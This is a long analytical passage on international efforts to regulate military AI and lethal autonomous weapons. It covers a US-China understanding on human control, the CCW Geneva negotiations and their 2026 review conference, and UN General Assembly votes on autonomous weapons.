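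No strike that either the United States or China is known to have made would clearly have violated the understanding. The narrow version would have allowed every operation in the table, and the broad version would clearly have ruled out only the Bakhmut attack, which Ukrainians carried out. Ukraine, Russia and Israel are not parties to the understanding. Of the operations in the table, the United States itself carried out the capture of Maduro and the strikes in Iran. Both versions would have allowed these unless quickly approving Maven's suggestions did not count as involvement. China has fought no recent war in which it could have broken the rule.

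Even the narrow version of the understanding forbids an automatic system that would answer a reported attack with a large missile salvo before any officer had decided to fire. There is no public evidence that either country has such a system for its conventional forces, but either might be tempted to build one if it feared losing its missiles in the first minutes of a war. Ruling it out is useful, but neither military has to change what it does now. The Pentagon's directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and China says that acceptable weapons must remain under human control.

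### What specialists propose next

Before the Beijing summit, Stokes and Remler wanted the leaders to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and then have experts settle what it means in practice. They also wanted the AI talks to include conventional weapons, so that each military could learn to tell the other's accidents from deliberate attacks. They thought agreed norms and standards might come later, beginning with principles that the United States already promotes. Washington and Beijing have since taken up part of this advice. Bessent's account suggests that the leaders have discussed conventional forces, but the detailed work on human control of nuclear weapons has not visibly begun.

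Stokes and Remler expect two objections. The first is that talking to Beijing encourages concessions. They reply that talks also let Washington deliver warnings, which can strengthen deterrence. The second is that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China, which has a poor record of keeping bilateral promises. They cite a 2015 cybersecurity deal in which both governments promised not to support hacking for commercial secrets. Within a few years American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Stokes and Remler answer that the United States has an established policy on military AI, so its diplomats can speak with authority. That is a good reason not to fear talks, but it would not stop China from breaking a promise that the United States kept. Their better defence is that very little of what they propose would hurt the United States if China cheated.

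American and Chinese experts have done some of the preparatory work unofficially since 2019, in meetings run by Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's security institute. They found that they needed parallel lists of definitions, one American and one Chinese, to understand each other. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (October 2025) observed that the two sides still had no agreed glossary. It added that Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control" more concretely, while the Americans did not use the term. This matters for Shenzhen because any text of that understanding would have to express human involvement in both languages.

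Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, goes beyond vocabulary. In it, an American and a Chinese author each give a view from their own country on steps the two governments could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Neither author can commit a government, but ideas from unofficial talks can reach officials who would hesitate to propose them first, and a joint paper lessens the suspicion that a proposal is a trick by the other side.

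In a lecture at Tsinghua on 30 June, Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), suggested a more ambitious step, a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. Geiss said the United States and China should take up the issue. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Geiss considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. At the same event, Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, said the two countries should lead in making rules instead of waiting for Europe.

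A moratorium has some advantages over a treaty that limits existing weapons. Governments give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it, and a temporary pause requires less trust than a permanent ban. A moratorium could cover weapons that keep learning during combat and expand their abilities beyond what their makers expected. China already lists that feature among those that make a weapon unacceptable, and few American commanders would want a weapon whose behavior their testers could not predict.

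A threshold would be hard to set because software usually improves gradually. Even a drone that adjusts slightly to new terrain is learning in a sense, and scientists would have to decide how much adjustment was too much without seeing either country's classified weapons. A rival could secretly cross the threshold with a software update. The trailing country could also use the moratorium to catch up, so the leader might insist on a threshold that it had already passed. The moratorium would then bind only the trailing country, which would have no reason to accept it.

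### Whether these steps refute the argument for failure

The record since Lima does not refute the argument that a treaty would fail, because that argument concerns a binding treaty that limits weapons. Nothing agreed so far is binding or requires either military to retire a weapon, admit an inspector or accept a penalty. People who accept the argument's four premises would expect this sort of agreement, because a government can safely promise to keep humans involved if the promise takes away no advantage and nobody can check it.

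The September channel and the Shenzhen understanding do count against a more sweeping claim by some opponents of arms control, that talks with China on AI are pointless because Beijing wants only to slow the United States down. Neither would slow American development, yet China accepted the channel in writing and has not publicly disputed Bessent's account of the understanding. It did so even though Washington was making no concessions on technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne reports Bessent's view that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on its military use. That seems plausible for a promise that requires so little of China. A promise that significantly reduced China's military strength might well require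 US concessions on chips, which Washington is instead moving to restrict further.

Because the promises are cheap, they also say little about whether either side would keep a more demanding one. Suppose Washington puts the chance that China would honour a treaty on autonomous weapons at 50%. A Chinese government would probably accept the Shenzhen understanding whether or not it meant to honour such a treaty, so its acceptance should leave the estimate at 50%. A costlier step would be more informative. Imagine that China let American officers observe a large drone exercise, that any honest government would have agreed to this, and that 60% of governments planning to cheat would have refused. The estimate should then rise to:

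0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71

In the earlier example of two evenly matched sides, where building alone was dangerous for the builder, restraint became the better choice once confidence in the other side passed two thirds. Only gestures that required a sacrifice could raise confidence to that level, and one might be enough.

A published text of the Shenzhen understanding would be somewhat harder to agree on than the present version, because each government would have to defend particular words to its own generals. Trump and Xi will have an early opportunity to negotiate one in Miami, where they are due to meet again in mid-December. Military planners have to prepare for the two men's successors, but for now the arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they were "never going to have a problem" while both of them remained in power (Ng, 2026, *Trump,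 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The US and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008 and rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft since 2014, but neither has led to a limit on any weapon. Optimists can point instead to 1963, when Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline less than two months before they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

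## The Geneva talks, where every state has a veto

The United States and China also discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of 126 other governments can block what they propose. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a definition of these weapons and on elements for a future instrument. In November they could not agree to negotiate a treaty, so they settled for two more years of drafting and left the instrument's legal form open.

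### How the convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its 1980 main text sets general rules for joining, leaving and amending it, while five protocols limit particular weapons. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and munitions left unexploded after a war. A government must accept at least two protocols to join, and a new protocol binds only the governments that accept it. The United States and China have accepted all five protocols.

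A treaty on autonomous weapons could become the convention's sixth protocol, and the convention's rules would then settle some matters that the United States and China would have to negotiate for a separate treaty. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states accept it, and it applies only between states that have accepted it. If the United States joined and China did not, the protocol would not bind American forces in a war with China. A state that withdraws stays bound for another year, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. Neither country could therefore lawfully drop the limits just before a war over Taiwan, though it could still break them.

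The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes if no party objects. If each party had only a 1% chance of objecting, and each decided independently, a proposal would pass about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). In practice, governments do not decide independently. Many follow allies or regional groups, and few like to block alone, so most proposals depend on the handful of states that are willing to.

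### From expert meetings to an agreed report

The talks began with three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all of them and had produced eleven guiding principles by 2019. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, attributes the slow progress partly to distrust between governments and partly to a habit of treating a treaty as the only worthwhile result.

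In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Those words let governments that oppose a treaty help draft what might become one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the governments' proposals in a "rolling text" and kept revising it. The group met for 30 days over three years. The annual meeting of the convention's parties in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

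Support for the text grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted 76 such countries in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the convention, more than half of its membership.

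The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September 2026. Delegates assessed it at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Both assessments are fair, because the United States, Russia and China had accepted the same description of an autonomous weapon, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us", but supporters of a treaty had given up much of what they wanted to say about such weapons. Human Rights Watch still judged the result a sufficient foundation for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*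 (2026).

### The definition

In den Bosch listed the five parts of his draft in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (2025): a working definition, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability.

The agreed definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without an operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the station, so the older wording left the station out. In den Bosch maintained that the new wording means the same. Sari doubts this because in a modern network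 one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may attack, and these roles can change from one attack to the next.

On Sari's reading, a component might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute to an attack. A decision-support program like the Pentagon's Maven is outside the definition while it advises a person, but it might be covered if its output went straight to a drone that attacked without further approval. Governments might then have to review the program's legality as they would a weapon's.

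The word "lethal" caused a separate dispute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how some delegates objected in September 2025 that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic, and that autonomous weapons also injure people and destroy property. The agreed text keeps the reference to loss of life. But according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put on record before the group adopted the text that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. A warship's missile defence that could also shoot down a crewed aircraft would therefore probably meet the definition, even though its makers built it to stop missiles.

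Such a broad definition does not constrain a navy as long as no restrictions are attached to it. The text also allows governments to revise the definition later, and an earlier draft expressly mentioned excluding certain types of system. A government that accepted a broad definition in September may well ask for exclusions once a binding rule depends on it.

China's acceptance of the agreed definition is a smaller concession than it may seem. The definition includes the first two features on China's own list, lethality and autonomy, but does not require a weapon to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to evolve. China drew up its list to identify the weapons it would ban, so it can accept a broad description of autonomous weapons and still insist that only a few of them are unacceptable.

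### What the text would prohibit

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, shows the first tier before the final bargaining. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It would also prohibit attacks on civilians, and any use of a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States would have to refrain from making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for a few for training and countermeasures.

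The first tier would prohibit only uses that are already illegal. The rule on effects is still valuable because it applies an old principle to the main worry about autonomy. A commander who sent a drone into a jammed area without knowing what it might hit would struggle to comply. But Brazil's delegate said in September that the final text had diluted the prohibitions and no longer recognised the one on effects, according to the United Nations transcript.

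The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the first tier to go beyond existing law. Besides a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, which can change. For example, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a drone strikes it. Drafts before July 2026 contained a limit of this kind, but the group removed it.

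The ban on targeting people is the more contentious of the two. The ICRC argues that a machine would have trouble recognising soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and that police forces and criminals might acquire the weapons too. A general could answer that an army may lawfully attack enemy soldiers, and that they are the only people on some stretches of front. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which using these weapons would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, but a ban would also forbid their use in the exceptional cases where that risk was low.

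The two incidents in Ukraine show what these additions would change. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the Bakhmut drones attacked people on the ground, so the first rule would have forbidden the mission. Existing law might have allowed it if the unit had good reason to believe that only enemy soldiers were there. The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia was searching for a propane tank at a petrol station, which is not a military objective by nature. The second rule would have forbidden attacking that target, whether or not the Russian army had a lawful reason to do so.

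### What the text would regulate

The second tier concerns weapons that states may keep. The December draft lists five measures that states should take to keep human judgement and control over them:

1. Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
2. Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
3. Ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning as it goes.
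4. Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself.
5. Keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects.

These precautions are sensible, but the text uses "should" rather than "must", and several leave much to the commander's judgment. An area limit could mean one street or fifty kilometres of front. The fourth measure would allow a drone to fly beyond radio contact if it disables itself afterwards. That is closer to the Pentagon's directive than to China's stated standard that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

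According to the United Nations transcript, France's delegate said after the September session that limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission were absent and needed more work. Of the five measures, this one is closest to China's objection to weapons that evolve. If China is serious about that objection, it has a good reason to ask for such limits in 2027, though its short statement at the preparatory meeting did not mention them.

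Other deletions concern evidence. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, all of which the draft report of July 2026 had still required, according to the ICRC. Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards how a weapon came to attack a target. Without it, investigators may be unable to tell a malfunction from an unlawful order, and sealed records under a scheme like Altmann's would contain little about the machine's part in an attack. Cuba also regretted the loss of explainability and of any reference to ethics.

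Delegates disagreed on whether the two-tier approach had survived. France and Spain said it had, while Cuba listed it among the concerns missing from the text. The disagreement may be about whether a prohibition that repeats existing law counts as a tier, as it does for a government that considers existing law sufficient. New Zealand and Mexico still want negotiators to write clear prohibitions alongside the regulations.

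### Human control and accountability

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the wording of two rival camps. "Context-appropriate" is close to the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", while most supporters of a treaty prefer "control". In September delegates spoke of "control and human judgment" instead. The new order may be only stylistic, but "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Italy's delegate said that people may exercise both "directly or indirectly". A commander who chose the area and the time, and then lost contact with the drones, could plausibly claim indirect control.

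The American delegation praised these paragraphs as critical advances. Turkey accepted them on the understanding that they set no new standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Cuba regretted that the text did not call for meaningful control throughout a weapon's life. The compromise held because each military could interpret the wording as consistent with its present practice. The United States and China could use the same wording in any text of their own, but they have not yet agreed on a common rule.

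Under the December draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States would have to investigate possible violations, act on what they found and keep the weapons within a human chain of command. They should also train operators and give them controls they can understand. Prosecutors would still have to prove a commander's intent in a criminal trial, so the gap that Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes would remain.

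The investigations would also be internal. The December draft contains no inspections, no duty to report to other parties and no penalties for breaking the rules. It only encourages states to share voluntarily how they review weapons. Even if the parties adopted the whole draft as a protocol, it would do almost nothing about the third and fourth premises. Washington and Beijing would each have to take the other's word that its drones stayed within their limits.

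### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. On the first day, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By objecting to the agenda, a government can use up scarce time at a week-long conference without having to defend a position on autonomous weapons.

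Peru proposed a binding protocol, while the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text. In September the American delegation had already asked for a multi-year mandate, more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. There is a real case for more time, because the group had not settled when a state must review a weapon again after changing its software. But a five-year process would also have let armies buy the weapons in the meantime, and a non-binding text would not have legally obliged anyone to give them up.

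Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a protocol, according to Jurist. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist's description is somewhat weaker than that headline, saying the 98 either support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument since its monitoring began. Under the rules of the talks, a single state can still block a protocol, however many others support it.

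China told the preparatory meeting in September that it supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and expected a "mutually acceptable mandate", but it neither asked for a treaty mandate nor opposed one. Jurist's and AFP's accounts of the November outcome both name the United States and Russia as reluctant or opposed, and neither mentions China. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent.

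China's delegates also seem to speak less than their American and Russian counterparts. Automated Decision Research found that only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten or more times by the last morning of the September session. China may have had fewer objections, or it may be letting others block a treaty that it supports in principle but doesn't want soon, which would let it keep both its reputation and its weapons. The record is consistent with the second explanation but doesn't prove it. If Washington and Moscow dropped their opposition, China's response would be a firmer test.

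The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Its president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties had agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument". He explained to AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", in a report published by The New Indian Express as *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The GGE will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

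The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down". The new mandate requires the group to produce an instrument, while the old one required only elements of one. But the United States and Russia gave up very little by agreeing to it, because they can object to any sentence during the drafting and then to making the finished text binding.

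### The argument over consensus

Supporters of consensus argue that it keeps the major military powers in the talks. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate said in September that a binding instrument could hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons stayed outside it. Japan and South Korea also stressed the presence of the major powers, and South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks elsewhere. The agreed definition is the best evidence for this view, because a majority could have written a stronger one years earlier, but the United States, Russia and China would have had no reason to use it.

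Consensus also protects governments from being outvoted on weapons they consider vital, which makes it safer for them to attend and explain their positions. Russia and the United States were among the most frequent speakers in both sessions of 2026. Their speeches may have helped or delayed the talks, but other governments learned in some detail what each country would accept.

Opponents reply that the major powers keep taking part in the talks because they can block anything there. Their strongest evidence is Austria's complaint about what happened in September. Dozens of governments had supported a text that took nearly three years to write, but a few delegations changed it in the final week, and supporters had to accept the changes or lose the report. Under consensus, the least willing government has the most influence, especially just before a deadline. Panama's delegate doubted that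 another round of the same discussions was worth its cost and suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if the old mandate continued. The Philippines objected to treating the subject as mainly a matter for the great military powers.

A government may have reasons to block a protocol even if it could simply decline to join. Turkey's statement on 4 September suggests one. Its delegate insisted that the text was not evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that form when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. These rules can bind a country that never signed the treaty in which they first appeared. India gave another reason when it warned against stigmatising new technologies. A protocol could make autonomous weapons harder to sell or use alongside allies, even for a country that stayed out.

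The convention contains a partial way round a veto. Panama suggested exploring Article 8, under which a majority of the parties can require a conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough, since 65 of the 128 parties make a majority. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way that governments adopted the original convention, which was by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations without American or Russian permission, but would probably need that permission to adopt a protocol inside the CCW.

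Consensus has produced a binding rule here before, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, but few armies badly wanted those weapons. Autonomous weapons are much more useful, so the same procedure has so far produced only wording that requires little of the major powers. Blanchard argues that non-binding results can still influence behaviour and prepare the ground for law. That is probably true of the shared definition, which an American or Chinese negotiator could copy into a bilateral text. It seems less likely for measures that each government can interpret as describing what it already does.

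### What the 2027 sessions must decide

The group first has to settle its working methods. The United States wants subgroups of legal and technical experts, along with regular voluntary exchanges about how each state applies humanitarian law to these weapons. The exchanges could reassure Washington and Beijing a little, as long as the two describe real procedures and not just principles. But more subgroups would suit large delegations, and a small country with one disarmament diplomat in Geneva could not attend them all.

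The group must then decide which deleted passages to reopen. Thöni told AFP that the next phase should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states may keep but regulate. For the forbidden weapons, delegates must mainly choose whether to restate existing law or to add something like the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people. For the regulated ones, they still have to settle how predictable a weapon must be, whether it may change its own mission, and how large a software change should trigger a new legal review. The last point is especially difficult because armies at war may update a drone's software every few weeks.

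No participant has given verification much prominence. If the instrument is to restrain the United States and China, the group would eventually have to discuss what evidence one party could show another, such as records or observed tests. Turkey has already said on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Sealed records of attacks would meet that condition better than software inspections would.

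The parties have postponed the choice of legal form, but it will affect the drafting from the first session. Diplomats will argue harder over "must" and "should" if they think the text may become law than if they expect a declaration. Leaving the form open keeps the sceptics in the talks, but gives them a reason to weaken every sentence in case it becomes binding. Switzerland has said it would accept a combination of binding and political commitments. The group could, for example, put a few prohibitions in a protocol and the detailed measures on testing and training in a declaration.

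Such a division would let the major powers accept the prohibitions one at a time. A ban on weapons that rewrite their own missions might be a good first step, for the same reasons that they suit a moratorium. If the group cannot agree even on that by the end of 2028, the parties will face the same choice as in November 2026, with each state still able to veto, although supporters of a treaty would then have a fuller text to take to another forum.

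## The General Assembly and a treaty without the major powers

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. A large majority has voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The Assembly has not yet started negotiating a treaty, although supporters of one probably have the votes to do so.

### What a majority can do

Under the UN Charter, a recommendation on international peace and security needs two thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. In the final vote on the 2025 resolution, 164 states voted in favour and six against. Of those 170 votes, 114 in favour would have been enough.

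With a majority of that size, the Assembly can request reports, hold consultations, call a conference to negotiate a treaty, and open the text for signature, but it cannot make any government sign. Its disarmament resolutions are recommendations, so the United States and China may lawfully ignore them.

Two earlier treaties had very different results. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote five days later. Russia never signed, but China joined in 2020, the year after President Trump renounced the American signature. The Assembly also launched the negotiations for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. That treaty had 74 parties by October 2025, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions,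 Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), but no nuclear-armed state has joined. China will evidently accept a treaty it could not block if it has to give up little. It would have to give up more under a serious ban on autonomous weapons than it did under the rules on arms exports.

### The yearly resolutions

Members vote twice on each resolution. The first vote is in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member. The second is in the full Assembly, or plenary, and only this vote adopts the resolution. The totals differ because delegations sometimes miss a vote or change their position.

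| Year | What the Assembly requested | Committee vote | Plenary vote | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2025 | Completion of the draft elements in Geneva, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
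| 2026 | — | 163 in favour | — | — | — | — |

Votes are listed as for, against and abstaining. The last three columns show the 2023 committee vote, reported by Breaking Defense, and the 2024 and 2025 plenary votes. The 2026 figure, from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, covers only votes in favour and apparently refers to the autumn committee vote. It is not evidence that the United States has changed its position, since the 2025 resolution got 164 votes in the plenary without American support.

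The United States voted for the first resolution but warned that it "should not undercut the GGE", the expert group in Geneva. James Lewis of CSIS told Breaking Defense that this was "pretty much what the Russians said" when they voted no. In 2025 the United States voted no, as did Russia, Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea.

The 2025 resolution was weaker in one respect than the 2024 resolution, which Washington had supported. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots complains that the new text arranged no further consultations and merely encouraged governments to "conduct further exchanges".

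But the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) did mention future negotiations. Members voted separately on the paragraph that mentioned them, with 138 in favour, five against and 14 abstaining, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The whole resolution received 164 votes in favour. Most of the difference is because 20 fewer states took part in the vote on the paragraph, but more states also opposed it or abstained, 19 compared with 13 on the whole resolution.

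China abstained even in 2023, when the Assembly asked only for a report. Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots told Breaking Defense that China disagreed with parts of that text concerning characteristics and definitions. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, thought China was reluctant to give the Assembly a larger role and preferred Geneva, where it has a veto. Zhao's explanation better accounts for China's abstentions on three different texts.

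The UN's *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records that Russia's delegate said that year that the resolution sought to undermine the CCW. Russia has also complained that governments negotiated the treaty on cluster munitions outside the UN framework, according to another UN record. The Assembly is part of that framework, so Russia's main concern may be that it has no veto either in the Assembly or in negotiations outside the UN.

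### The resolutions on military AI in general

In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of resolutions on AI in the military domain. These mainly concern uses other than autonomous weapons, including the decision-support systems that the Geneva definition leaves out. Their subject matter therefore covers decapitation-capable AI better than that of any other UN track, but they are also the furthest from producing law.

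In 2025 the sponsors' main new proposal was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegate told the committee that they did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a UN transcript. The plenary adopted the text by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. Reaching Critical Will counted 163 votes in favour in the earlier committee vote, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 166.

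The United States, Russia, Israel, Burundi and North Korea voted against the text in the plenary. China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it almost certainly voted in favour. SIPRI notes that China had abstained in the committee a year before. Beijing is now more willing than Washington to discuss this subject at the UN, though the three days of discussion don't commit it to anything.

In 2025 the Assembly also voted on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution demands that "human control and oversight" continue over these systems until governments have eliminated nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France, which have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, voted against it, as did Russia.

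They could have voted this way without abandoning those promises, because the resolution covers much more than the decision to launch and links human control to nuclear disarmament, which nuclear-armed governments resist. But the vote shows that a government may reject an Assembly text even when it accepts the central idea. Washington and Beijing had agreed on a narrower version in Lima a year earlier, in a single sentence they wrote themselves.

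### The deadline of 2026

Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) recalls that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments in 2023 to conclude a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. He favoured a two-tier approach. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, joined his appeal, and they renewed it in August 2026 with a warning, quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

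By November Guterres was asking for less. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he urged governments, in a video message to the CCW review conference in Geneva, to move towards negotiating an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". They did not agree to that either, and Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia had insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the new mandate.

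The Geneva group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, so governments will miss the deadline of 31 December 2026 by at least two years. Guterres, who leaves office that day, never had the power to enforce the deadline. It gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but the United States and Russia faced no obvious consequences for letting it pass.

### Two ways to negotiate without a veto

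Campaigners want willing governments to start negotiating without the others. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots argues that starting negotiations matters more than where they take place. It thinks one year would be enough for the negotiations because the Geneva draft is already a starting point.

The Assembly could call a negotiating conference. In the December 2025 plenary vote, 177 states took part. If the same number voted on a conference, and the 130 that have expressed support for a binding instrument all voted for it while the other 47 voted against it, the proposal would get 73% of the votes, more than two thirds.

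But some of the 130 would probably hesitate. SIPRI reports that governments wanted the Geneva group to complete its mandate, which ended in 2026, before they opened a parallel process. They can now make the same argument for waiting until 2028. Austria and its co-sponsors have also preserved a large majority by proposing resolutions that change little. A vote on a conference would show how many of those supporters want a treaty enough to defy the United States, Russia and perhaps China.

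An Assembly conference would be open to every UN member, including the 65 or so that do not belong to the CCW. Delegates could also discuss issues beyond humanitarian law, such as police use of autonomous weapons or the risk of accidental war. SIPRI warns that more participants and subjects tend to slow talks. Money is a problem too. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* describes delegations weighing the cost of each proposal in 2025 because the UN was short of cash.

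The other possibility is a coalition of governments that negotiates outside the UN, as Norway and others did for cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. Wan and colleagues identify four ways in which that effort, known as the Oslo Process, differed from the CCW:

1. Governments committed themselves to a shared goal before they began negotiating.
2. They set a deadline of two years.
3. They allowed votes, so no state had a veto.
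4. Campaigners and other civil society groups took part alongside governments.

The first condition probably matters most. The United States could attend an Assembly conference and try to weaken the text before losing the vote, whereas a coalition can leave out governments that reject its goal. The coalition's treaty is therefore likely to be stronger but have fewer members. Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it stays blocked. He thinks their decision depends on what the Geneva group achieves in 2027 and 2028, and on their political will.

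SIPRI's main worry is that parallel forums could duplicate each other's work or produce incompatible rules. Two sets of rules have covered landmines for more than 25 years. Most governments have banned anti-personnel mines altogether, while the United States and China accept only the weaker restrictions in a CCW protocol. Autonomous weapons could end up under a similar pair of agreements. That would probably suit both camps better than one text that neither wanted, as long as governments did not use the stronger treaty as an excuse to stop working on the weaker one.

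### The case for banning weapons that target people

A stand-alone treaty could include the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons that the Geneva draft lacks. The ICRC has proposed this ban since 2021 and argued for it again after the November conference, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). Its practical arguments, as in Geneva, are that machines may fail to recognise protected people and that the weapons may spread.

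The ICRC also makes an ethical argument that would apply even if the software made no mistakes. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, but it assumes that someone decides to do so and is responsible for it. When an autonomous weapon attacks a person, its software has matched sensor data to a general description, and nobody has made a decision about that particular person. The ICRC believes this violates the victim's dignity and means the attacker has abandoned moral responsibility.

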